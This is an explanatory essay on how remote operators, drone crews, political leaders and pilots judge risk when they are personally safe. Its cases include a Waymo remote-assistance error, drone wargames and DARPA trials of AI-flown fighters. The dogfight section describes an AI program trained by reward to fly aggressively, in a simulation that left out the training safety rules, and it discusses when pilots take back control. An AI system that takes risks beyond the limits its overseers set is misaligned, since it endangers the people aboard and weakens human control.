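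On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to remote assistance about whether the bus had active signals. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

Because the car had asked the agent for a fact rather than for permission to take a risk, the wrong answer looks more like an error of perception than a sign of high risk tolerance. However, an agent who thought little was at stake might have answered without looking properly. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Given the agent's location, Waymo's overseas staffing is unlikely to explain either problem, but a connection within the United States could also have been slow.

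In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, including one before the agent replied and another that followed the Waymo. Evidently, being inside a car does not guarantee that a driver will take care around children outside it. A driver who passes a stopped school bus faces much less danger than the children do, so sharing the vehicle's fate gives the driver little reason to stop.

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The school bus incident shows that this protection can fail when the car lacks the information to recognise bad advice. With remote assistance, fewer choices depend on the operator's attitude, but the car may still rely on the operator for the most important information.

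Some robotaxi crashes involve remote staff but are not evidence about their decisions. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb. Nothing in the available account indicates that the agent had a decision to make before the collision.

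### Ships run from shore

A ship's operator can work from a control centre on land, with or without a crew aboard. Lynch, Banks and colleagues describe levels of control in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that range from a person making every decision to a ship acting without notifying anyone. At the "directed" level, the ship may suggest an action but needs the operator's permission to carry it out, so the human is in the loop. At the next level, "delegated", the human is on the loop: the ship reports its planned action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time. A bold operator can therefore allow a risky course at the delegated level without actively approving it.

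Lynch and colleagues drew lessons for ships from a drone accident. On 13 June 2018, a British Watchkeeper surveillance drone crashed while trying to land at West Wales Airport. Five people were in the control station. The researchers compared what the crew did with what they should have done, using a model in which people's expectations guide what they look for and change with what they find. They concluded that awareness of the situation, clear roles, training and good displays are important for making decisions remotely.

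That analysis explains how people come to misunderstand a situation, not how much risk they will accept. If anything, one decision before the crash was cautious. The pilot had chosen to land early in case gusty crosswinds made several attempts necessary.

Ships could still be a good place to study shared fate, because short delays matter less at sea. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers only about 6 metres in a second, and its officers often need to plan a change of course minutes ahead. Lynch and colleagues note that ships are slower than aircraft but require earlier decisions because of their inertia. An extra second of delay would therefore be less likely to hide the effect of personal danger than it would in a car.

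The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, distinguishes between remotely controlled ships with seafarers aboard and those with nobody aboard. A researcher could give remote operators the same ship, displays and traffic with and without seafarers aboard, and measure how closely they pass other vessels. The operators would be equally safe in both cases, so if they left more room when seafarers were aboard, the reason would probably be concern for the crew. Putting the same operators on the ship's bridge, with the same displays, would add danger to themselves.

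### Sending a robot to a bomb

In bomb disposal, technicians often use a robot so that they can take more risk with the machine. They send it towards a suspicious bag so that an explosion will destroy the robot instead of killing a person.

A risk that is acceptable for a machine can be unacceptable for third parties. In an invented example, a technician on foot has a 1 in 500 chance of setting off a bomb, while a robot's clumsier arm raises the chance to 1 in 50. If the street is empty and an explosion would kill the technician, sending the technician causes an average of 0.002 deaths per bomb, and sending the robot causes none. If people are still in nearby homes and an explosion would kill two of them on average, the expected number of deaths is 0.006 with the technician and 0.04 with the robot. Sending the robot is therefore the right choice only if the residents leave first.

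The operator of a bomb disposal robot still has reason to be careful with it. If the robot breaks down beside the bomb, a technician may have to walk up to the bomb after all. An operator who expects to be that technician is risking their own safety as well as the robot.

As with aircraft, counting lost robots would not show whether operators take more risk than the job requires. It would be more useful to know what they do before an explosion. For instance, they might skip the X-ray of a suspicious bag when using a robot but insist on one before approaching on foot. If skipping the X-ray also put residents at greater risk, operators who were themselves safe would be accepting more danger to other people as well as to the robot.

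### Passengers and other road users

A remotely driven car shares the road with other people and may have passengers, unlike a bomb-disposal robot on an empty street or a drone over the sea. Its operator therefore can't avoid harm to others just by sacrificing the vehicle.

Even stopping can put people in danger. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated what happens when a remotely driven car loses its link and brakes to a standstill. They used about 186,000 starting scenes based on real traffic on a city street. When the car braked hard immediately, the vehicle behind often hit it. The simulation was not meant to estimate how often this would happen in real traffic.

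Suppose a remotely driven car is travelling at 50 km/h, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The remotely driven car loses its link and brakes at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. The crash could hurt the people in both cars but not the remote driver.

A passenger also changes how much risk the operator should accept. In the earlier calculation, the highest acceptable chance of a crash rose from 0.1% to 1% when the pilot moved from the aircraft to a remote station. If the same figures applied to a car with one passenger who would die in a crash, the limit would go back to 0.1%. A remote driver who gave other people's losses only a tenth of their proper weight would keep going until the chance reached 1%. Because the driver has no fear of dying to correct that mistake, their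 caution has to come from concern for the passenger.

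## Does distance make people readier to use force?

Remote drivers and pilots mostly hurt people by accident, but the crew of an armed drone may kill someone on purpose, from thousands of miles away and with no danger of return fire. Critics worry that this makes crews too ready to kill, and that commanders and governments may use force more often when they don't risk losing a pilot.

### Killing through a screen

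In 2010 Philip Alston, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, warned that drone crews might develop a "PlayStation mentality". They work far from the battlefield and see it only on screens, so killing could come to feel like a video game. Alston had not measured how crews behaved.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, argued that a control interface can act as a moral buffer between a person's decision and its result, weakening the person's sense of responsibility. Someone who clicks on an icon, or accepts a target that software has proposed, may not feel that they have killed anybody.

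Moral buffers can also exist in a cockpit. A bomber pilot may drop a weapon on a set of coordinates while flying too high to see anyone below, while a drone crew may watch one person for hours. If drone crews did kill more easily than pilots aboard their aircraft, the reason could be what they see on their screens rather than their physical safety.

A pilot in danger may still not think of the enemy as a person. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Peter Lee describes an attack in January 1918 by James McCudden, a British fighter ace. McCudden idled his engine to reduce the noise, glided out of the sun towards a German two-seater and opened fire from about 100 yards. He wrote that he hated to shoot down an opponent who hadn't seen him, but that the method suited his doctrine. He usually called his opponents "the Hun" and saved warmer words for a few German aces. Although he risked his life on every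 flight, he kept most of the people he killed at an emotional distance.

Lee also interviewed and corresponded with British drone crews. He argues that remote operation can make crews more visually and emotionally engaged with a target, because they watch a person's daily routine for long periods and then examine the scene after a strike. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, make a similar claim about close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. Howard had directed air strikes from the ground in Iraq. According to the article, drone crews are more passionate about these missions than about any others, because they see and hear their comrades under attack.

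Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the idea that crews forget the people on the screen are real, although they come from writers close to the military, and crews have an obvious interest in describing themselves as conscientious. Feeling involved with the people they see or hear can make crews either less or more willing to use force. They may hesitate to fire at a man they have watched with his children, but fire sooner if they hear friendly troops calling for help.

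### Distress after a strike

People who defend drone crews often point to their rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields and their impact on PTSD in military personnel*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite a study of US Army drone operators in which 8.2% developed the disorder within 24 months. They put the typical rate among deployed combat troops at 10% to 18%. This suggests that drone operators develop PTSD less often than combat troops, but comparing them with soldiers on the ground is a poor way to learn what changes when a pilot moves from the aircraft to a remote station.

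The rates also depend on how doctors define the disorder. A diagnosis normally requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and Xue and colleagues write that remote operators often don't meet this condition. They suggest that the rate may also be lower because operators hide their symptoms due to stigma, or because remote work really protects them. Elsewhere in the review, they describe PTSD rates among drone operators as comparable to or higher than those among some combat troops, which is hard to reconcile with the figures they give.

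Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) gave questionnaires to 41 Israeli drone operators for their study *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress symptoms*. Although 78% had viewed battlefield scenes, the group's average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the levels that suggest a diagnosis. A few operators could still have been in serious difficulty despite the low averages, and the sample was too small to estimate the rate of an uncommon illness precisely.

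Pilots of crewed aircraft would be a better comparison group than ground troops. Askonas and Howard claim that rates of PTSD and depression are at least as high among drone pilots as among those who fly crewed aircraft, but they give no figures.

Even perfect figures on distress among drone crews would not settle whether they are too ready to fire, because distress after a strike is not evidence of restraint before it. Suppose two crews each see 100 doubtful targets. One crew fires at 20 of them and the other at 5, and one strike in ten causes lasting distress. On average, the first crew will have 2 strikes that cause lasting distress and the second will have 0.5. The crew that fires more readily therefore suffers more, even though both react to killing in the same way.

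Distress after one strike could still make crews more reluctant to carry out another, or it could make them numb. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same crews over time and record the targets they declined to attack as well as those they hit. Xue and colleagues report that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only do surveillance, but that comparison doesn't cover the operators' decisions.

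### Five lives against one

Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) studied decisions directly in *Trolley dilemma in the sky*. They adapted the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

The participants were 172 civilian students at a private university in the American Midwest and 75 cadets at the US Air Force Academy. They used a joystick to fly a simulated drone, which the researchers built with software from the video game *Half-Life 2*. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions.

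In the military version, a missile was already flying towards five suspected terrorists when the participant learned that they were friendly soldiers. The participant had ten seconds to press a button and divert the missile to a place where it would kill one person. In the firefighting version, the drone fired "water missiles" at forest fires, and five firefighters appeared in the way. In the third version, a control, participants chose between photographing five people and photographing one.

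Every participant faced three dilemmas in the same order. Diverting the missile would kill a peer in the first, a commander in the second and a member of the participant's own family in the third.

Most participants diverted the missile when the single victim was a peer. Fewer did so when the victim was a family member, in both the military and firefighting versions. The civilians were more willing to sacrifice a relative for five firefighters than for five soldiers, and one explained that "firefighters have families at home". The cadets' choices did not differ significantly between the two versions in detailed tests. People who diverted the missile also took longer to decide when the victim was a relative than a peer, which Christen and colleagues interpret as a sign of emotional conflict.

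The experiment is one weak test of the video-game charge. Civilians who diverted the missile in at least two of the three dilemmas scored about 2 points higher on an aggression questionnaire afterwards than before, while the other civilians' scores barely changed. However, the same pattern appeared among those who had only taken photographs, so simulated killing can't explain it. The cadets showed no such difference.

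Several features of the design make the choices hard to interpret. The family dilemma always came last, so participants may have grown tired or used to the task by then. Participants also had to act to divert the missile, so anyone who froze would appear to have chosen to save the one person and let the five die. The researchers lost data from 28 of the 172 civilians, and only 75 of 98 cadet sessions produced complete results.

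Christen and colleagues varied the context and the victim, but every participant played a remote pilot sitting safely in front of a screen, so the results can't show whether a pilot aboard would choose differently. They also don't measure readiness to use force, because participants did not pick the target or fire the missile, and somebody died in the military and firefighting dilemmas whatever they chose. The study does show that equally safe people with identical controls can make different decisions depending on whose lives are at stake.

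### Can a safe crew afford to wait?

Removing the danger to the pilot might even reduce the use of force. A pilot under threat may have to shoot before being sure that the person below is an enemy. A remote crew never need to fire in self-defence, so they can keep watching until they know more.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A pilot sees someone who may be about to fire a missile. Killing a civilian by mistake would do 100 units of harm. If the person is hostile and the pilot holds fire, the expected harm is 10 units to other people, plus 90 units to the pilot if the pilot is aboard. The pilot should fire only if holding fire has a greater expected harm than a mistaken killing.

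| Pilot | Harm from sparing an attacker | Harm from killing a civilian, as the pilot counts it | Fire only if the chance that the person is hostile is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aboard | 10 + 90 = 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Remote | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| Remote, counting a civilian's death at a tenth of its value | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Leaving the aircraft made it reasonable for the pilot to accept a greater chance of a crash in the earlier weather calculation, but here it makes it reasonable to demand more certainty before killing somebody. A moral buffer could cancel that benefit, as the last row shows, because a remote pilot who gave too little weight to a civilian's death would fire as readily as a careful pilot in danger.

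Waiting helps less when the crew are protecting someone else. If holding fire would cause 100 units of harm to friendly troops, the remote pilot's threshold also falls to 50%. Crews providing close air support may therefore have to hurry even though they themselves are safe.

Friendly-fire counts give the argument some support. Askonas and Howard report only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan in which a drone hit US troops, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. They say this is because drones can stay overhead for a long time and more people can check a proposed strike. But they acknowledge that there were more crewed aircraft, and they give no rate per strike. The extra checks did not prevent the one drone incident, in which at least four groups had helped approve the attack.

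A lower rate would not necessarily come from the remote pilot's safety, either. A fast jet has to leave sooner than a Reaper because of its speed and fuel use, so even a patient pilot aboard would run out of time. To test the argument, researchers would need to compare crews with the same view, endurance and rules, and record how long each waited before firing.

### Whom do troops on the ground trust?

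Ground controllers, who direct air strikes from near the fighting, have a strong interest in how pilots respond to danger. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider asked roughly 450 US controllers and observers which kind of aircraft they would prefer in various situations (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). Askonas and Howard report that 63% preferred a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk. In interviews, controllers also said they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack aircraft than ten remotely piloted aircraft.

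Some of the controllers pictured drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers who had lost their emotional connection to the troops they were meant to protect. Alston feared instead that remote crews would care too little about the people they might kill.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Their survey measured preferences and did not test whether remote pilots performed worse. They used a snowball sample, in which participants refer people they know, so the 63% may not represent controllers in general.

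Askonas and Howard think unfamiliarity explains much of the distrust. On average, only about 20% of the strikes or other missions that respondents had controlled involved uncrewed aircraft. Respondents who had worked with them more than average were slightly more likely to prefer them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among those who had more contact than average with remote pilots, the share preferring uncrewed aircraft doubled, as did the share with no preference, but that result was not statistically significant either.

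The critics also object to the high-risk scenario itself. According to Askonas and Howard, insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down any fixed-wing aircraft providing close air support, so the controllers were probably imagining a situation they had never experienced. One controller told the researchers that frightened aircrews "won't come". If so, troops should want remote pilots, who can come to help despite the danger to the aircraft.

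Preferences may also have changed since the survey. A reply in War on the Rocks pointed to heavy demand for Predator and Reaper support during the battle for Raqqa in Syria, when other aircraft were available. But commanders may have asked for drones because drones could stay overhead for hours, whether or not the commanders trusted the crews more.

### Sending a drone instead of a pilot

A president who orders a strike is equally safe whether the aircraft is a drone or a crewed bomber, so shared fate cannot directly explain a preference for drones. But a drone removes the chance of having to answer for a pilot's death or capture. That motive is closer to moral hazard, or to the experiments on choosing for others, than to a pilot's fear of crashing.

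In *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions*, Macdonald and Schneider (2017) examined whether leaders' attitudes to risk affected their choice of weapons. They estimated George W. Bush's and Barack Obama's willingness to take risks by scoring the verbs each man used, then compared the results with each president's use of crewed and uncrewed weapons in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2013. In *How Will Trump Wage War?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, they report that the more cautious Obama relied heavily on drones, while Bush was readier to use crewed aircraft. Uncrewed air strikes rose from about 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama.

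The finding complicates the idea that drones appeal mainly to reckless leaders, since a cautious president may choose them to avoid losing people. But two presidents are very little evidence for a general theory. Armed drones had also become more capable and more plentiful by Obama's presidency, so he might have used them more than Bush did even if he had shared Bush's attitude to risk.

The figures also can't show how many of the 500 strikes would have happened without drones. A drone strike that replaces one by a crewed bomber doesn't increase the government's use of force, but a strike that replaces doing nothing does. CNAS (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, records that policymakers valued drones partly because they offered options where there had been none. That suggests that at least some drone strikes would not have happened without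 drones.

Polls about drones have a similar weakness. As CNAS (2016) pointed out, pollsters often ask whether people approve of drone strikes without asking about crewed strikes or other choices. A person who supports a drone strike might support any strike on the same target. Survey experiments deal with this by changing only the type of aircraft. *Wargame of Drones*, a 2022 paper by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, cites several studies, including Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, in which Americans were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft.

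CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* describes an experiment the think tank ran. Respondents, including 656 experts, imagined that their country or a close ally was in a territorial dispute. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version with drones or one with crewed aircraft. Nearly 70% were willing to send drones into the disputed territory, according to AFCEA's *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*. The type of aircraft significantly affected decisions about starting or escalating a conflict.

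Commanders sometimes want to put a pilot in danger because doing so shows that they are serious. In one of Lin-Greenberg's exercises, players could send a B-2 bomber or an uncrewed aircraft with similar abilities. Some chose the B-2 because it showed "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts* (2019). Many teams asked to send both, the drone to show capability and the bomber to show resolve.

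### When somebody shoots the drone down

Being readier to send a drone is different from being readier to retaliate when an enemy destroys it. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied retaliation in seven games with 28 players who had military experience. Each team of three to five acted as US military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis.

In every game, the fictional country of Katunia had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally. Four teams had lost an unarmed Predator drone. The other three had lost a crewed MC-12, and all four people aboard had died. Everything else in the scenario was the same.

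| What teams recommended or discussed | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crewed aircraft (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| An operation to recover the wreckage or bodies | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Danger that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Danger of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for future drones and a show of force near the border, and one team threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again. But the players joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that lost a crewed aircraft spoke more angrily and accepted more danger to punish the attack or recover the dead. They still tried to keep the conflict from growing, for example by choosing targets where few people would be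 hurt.

Seven games are a small sample, but the split would be unlikely by chance. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the probability that those three were the teams with the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

The two lost aircraft also differed in price, which Lin-Greenberg puts at $17 million for an MC-12 and just over $4 million for a Predator. Price probably mattered little, because the players who lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and did not mention the money. The larger problem is that the crew had died, so it is unclear whether officers would retaliate as strongly for a crewed aircraft if everyone survived.

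Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 US military officers. They read about the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued, and picked one of five responses, from no action to a limited air strike. On average, they chose a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even if the pilot survived. Officers may therefore care whether an enemy endangered their people, as well as whether anybody died.

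Real incidents fit this pattern, though each has complications. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Russia might have reacted more strongly to a second incident even if it had involved another drone. In 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an air strike. President Trump stressed that nobody had been aboard. Despite the drone's price, its loss did not lead to the kind of response that the crewed teams in the wargames recommended.

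But restraint after a loss can encourage more attacks, because a rival that expects little punishment for shooting down a drone has less reason to hold back. Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame that supports this concern. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of his talk on a book of the same name, reports his overall conclusion that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense.

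Whether drones increase the total amount of fighting depends on how many more aircraft are lost and how much less likely each loss is to lead to a strike. Suppose a government would send 10 crewed flights into a disputed area, the other side would shoot down one, and the chance of a retaliatory strike would be 80%. The expected number of strikes is 0.8. With drones, the government sends 60 flights and loses 12. If each loss has a 5% chance of leading to a strike, the expected number falls to 0.6. If the chance is 10%, it rises to 1.2, even though the government is still much less likely to retaliate for each loss.

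That calculation treats every loss alike, but a government may become less tolerant as losses mount. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to provoke stronger responses if they seriously weaken a country's ability to operate. The heavy Reaper losses in the 2026 war with Iran can't show whether shooting down drones would have started a war, because the United States and Iran were already fighting one. The United States also had other reasons to attack, so it is difficult to tell whether losing so many drones made it strike harder.

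## How do pilots behave when AI flies their own aircraft or the one beside them?

Drone crews, and the leaders who send drones on missions, are usually out of danger. A pilot aboard a fighter flown by AI, however, may die if the AI makes a mistake. In crewed-uncrewed teaming, a pilot can fly a fighter while directing AI-flown aircraft that carry nobody. That pilot's life is at risk, but losing one of the other aircraft doesn't kill a crew.

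Both arrangements could help researchers separate the effects of personal danger from the other effects of distance. A pilot whose fighter is under AI control is still in danger and can still see out of the cockpit, but no longer steers. A pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft makes some decisions that risk their own life and others that don't. However, most researchers have asked whether pilots trust the AI rather than how much risk they will accept. A pilot who leaves the AI in control may think the flight is safe, or may think the danger is worth accepting.

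### Five simulated dogfights

The US military's research agency, DARPA, began its Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) in 2019. DARPA planned for AI to fly the aircraft in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, while the pilot aboard directed other aircraft as a "battle manager". The programme started with AlphaDogfight, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that eight companies took part. In August 2020 the winning program, Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

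Falco attacked from the start, often firing as the two aircraft flew towards each other. US training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid firing from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out head-on shots. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that the simulation left out these limits. Banger said that following them in training forms habits, and that he might not be comfortable steering towards something he could collide with.

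Banger was sitting in a chair with a virtual-reality headset, so any reluctance probably came from habit rather than immediate danger. But Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed ACE, said both aircraft routinely broke the training limits, so habit did not hold Banger back completely. Falco also had exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft, and it aimed more precisely than a person could. The score doesn't show how much Banger's caution contributed to his defeat.

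Falco flew aggressively because of how it was trained. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions many times and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. Suppose, as an invented example, that a head-on pass raises the chance of a kill from 40% to 50% but adds a 5% chance of a collision. If engineers give 1 point for a kill and deduct 1 for a collision, the pass gains 0.10 points and loses 0.05 on average, so the program learns to make it. If they deduct 5 points for a collision, the average loss rises to 0.25 points and the program learns to avoid the pass. Engineers can therefore make an AI bolder or more cautious by changing one number. A pilot aboard an aircraft flown by that AI would have to accept the level of risk the engineers chose or take over.

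### Taking back the controls

ACE researchers wanted to know when pilots would take over from the AI. In 2021 the journalist Sue Halpern watched two trials at the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory, which she describes in *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In* (Halpern, 2022), a repost of her New Yorker article. In one, a pilot in a simulator played a simple battle-management game while AI flew his aircraft in a dogfight. An eye tracker recorded how often and for how long he looked up from the game to check on the AI. He could also stop the engagement, which pilots call "paddling off". The researchers counted both actions as signs of distrust.

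The researchers had scripted some engagements to go well and others to put the aircraft in danger. Katharine Woodruff, one of the researchers, told Halpern that pilots mostly left the AI in control when it behaved appropriately and took over when it didn't. A pilot who had recently ejected from an aircraft was deeply suspicious of the AI. The pilot Halpern watched stopped the AI even when it could have gained a good attacking position. He was in no physical danger in the simulator, but he said he wanted to find out "what is too conservative, and what is going to get me killed".

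In a later trial, a veteran pilot complained that the AI was too cautious. His aircraft and its opponent had chased each other in circles, and he said that in a real battle he would have taken more risk to gain a better position. Yet he let the AI keep fighting and almost always rated his trust in it as high. A pilot can evidently leave an AI in control while disagreeing with how much risk it takes. His comment is weak evidence of what he would do in combat, because he made it on the ground.

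The number of takeovers alone can't show whether a pilot's trust is justified. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of 100 engagements. One pilot takes over in those 10. Another takes over in 10 engagements that were going well and misses every mistake. Both have a takeover rate of 10%, but only the first would be a useful safeguard.

Pilots can misjudge automation even when their own lives are at risk. Some fighters have a system called Auto-GCAS, which takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. During testing it sometimes pulled up for no reason, and test pilots remained wary of it for years. Halpern reports that the system has since saved at least eleven lives. A pilot who switched it off out of fear would have been in more danger.

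### Another aircraft coming at you

Tom Schnell, who founded the Iowa laboratory, doubted that pilots react in a simulator as they do in real flight. "Everyone's a hero in the sim," he told Halpern. To test trust properly, he said, "you have to have another piece of metal coming right at you." In the air, the pilot also feels the acceleration of a hard turn, which can make it difficult to look around or concentrate on another task.

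Researchers fitted sensors to the cockpit of an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, to record a pilot's reactions. According to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*, a safety pilot in the front seat moved the controls according to the AI's decisions, so to the pilot being studied it was as if the AI were flying.

This is closer to the ideal experiment on shared fate than a simulator is, because a collision could have killed the pilot, although the safety pilot made that less likely.

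*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which nine pilots each took part in nine live-flight scenarios, managing a mission while an autonomous agent controlled their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked how often pilots disengaged the autonomy, how much they checked on it and how hard they were working. They concluded that these measurements could indicate trust in real time, and checked them against conventional trust questionnaires. They did not assess whether the pilots had trusted the autonomy too much, too little or about the right amount, leaving that for later work.

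The experiment measured trust only when danger was present, so it could not determine how danger affects trust. Determining that would require a comparison with the same pilots in a simulator, where the lack of acceleration could also affect how often they looked up at the AI.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, later tested an aid meant to help pilots divide their attention between watching the autonomy and doing other tasks. The study again used live combat manoeuvres and only simulated the AI's control of the aircraft. With the aid, pilots performed better on their tasks, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower mental workload. More trust is an improvement only if the autonomy is reliable, and these flights did not test how a pilot would cope with an AI that really had control and made a mistake.

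### AI at the controls of an F-16

In late 2022, AI began flying the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16, with pilots aboard who could disconnect it. Engineers had to test it in the air partly because an AI may rely on quirks of its simulator. The program that beat human pilots in simulation initially had no rules to stop it from overstressing the airframe, so engineers added such rules before the real flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

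The X-62A fought its first dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the AI followed all the training rules. It flew more cautiously than Falco had in 2020 because people who knew that pilots would be aboard both aircraft had set it limits and tested it against them. Danger to a pilot can therefore influence how an AI flies, even though the AI has no life to lose.

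Kohler (2024) writes in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on engagements. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and neither turned, they would have collided in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who noticed a fault at that point would have had almost no time to respond.

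The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights, or in the 21 flights that Air & Space Forces Magazine says came before them. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. If every flight had the same chance of needing a takeover, 21 flights without one would be compatible with a rate of up to about 13%. The absence of takeovers is also poor evidence of how ordinary pilots would behave, because these were test pilots whose main task, in a carefully staged programme, was to watch the AI. A battle manager would have other work to do. DARPA has not said who won the dogfights, because the results are classified.

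Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the AI-controlled X-62A in 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that the aircraft pulled turns at five times the force of gravity and came within 1,000 feet of a human-piloted F-16. After about an hour, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the AI with deciding whether to launch weapons. He had risked his life on the AI's flying, so his confidence in its flying is some evidence that it flies well. But the flight gave him little reason to trust its judgement about whom to attack, and a mistake there would kill someone other than him.

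### Directing aircraft that carry nobody

The US Air Force calls its planned uncrewed wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. They are meant to cost less than a crewed aircraft and to carry out broad orders from a pilot in a nearby fighter, who would not have to steer them. In April 2024, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force expected to field more than a thousand within a decade and would give development contracts to two or three companies later that year.

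A CCA has no crew aboard, but a pilot flying beside it can still die if it malfunctions, since it might collide with the fighter or fire at the wrong aircraft. Major Ross Elder, a test pilot, flew his F-15 alongside an experimental drone called the Valkyrie. He described "a very strange feeling" when flying beside something that made its own decisions, according to *A.I. Brings the Robot Wingman to Aerial Combat*. General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, warned that pilots would resist CCAs unless completely satisfied that the aircraft were safe to fly with.

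Someone operating the same drone from the ground would not have this reason to be careful. A pilot near the drone may therefore be quicker to notice odd behaviour, or quicker to take control when the drone is working properly.

The arrangement was also tested in flight in 2024, when a battle manager aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-controlled L-29s (Operator Performance Laboratory, 2024). The L-29s then worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets. The sensors and weapons were simulated, so the battle manager could give orders without any danger of enemy fire.

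### Does one faulty drone spoil trust in the rest?

Pilots who direct several drones must decide which ones to rely on. In earlier laboratory studies, one unreliable device sometimes lowered people's trust in the reliable ones beside it, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. If fighter pilots reacted this way, a single faulty CCA could lead them to neglect or micromanage three good ones.

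Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, in a realistic cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024) describes their paper, *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. In each of six scenarios, the pilot monitored four CCAs for errors, reported unusual behaviour and chose one of them to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable aircraft.

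The pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when an unreliable one was present. They reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone. In some cases, the researchers gave the drones different names and capabilities to see whether this helped pilots tell them apart, but it made no significant difference.

Lyons warned against relying on one small study. A simple comparison of the same 13 people in two conditions can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so the pilots might have lost some trust in the good drones undetected. A faulty drone also could not hit the pilots. In real flight, a pilot who had just avoided a collision with one drone might keep further away from all of them.

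Early performance may matter more. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) studied 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Scielzo and Lin both work for the training company CAE, which paid for the study. Participants sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs against enemy air defences. In each mission, the drones' combined sensors rated five possible targets, some of which were decoys, and participants chose which to attack.

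Trust averaged 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the early ratings were accurate and 2.4 where they were wrong. According to the paper's text, one mission had three wrong ratings followed by two right ones, and another had three right ratings followed by two wrong ones. Trust differed significantly between these missions even though their overall accuracy was similar, so Scielzo and Lin suggest that first impressions matter.

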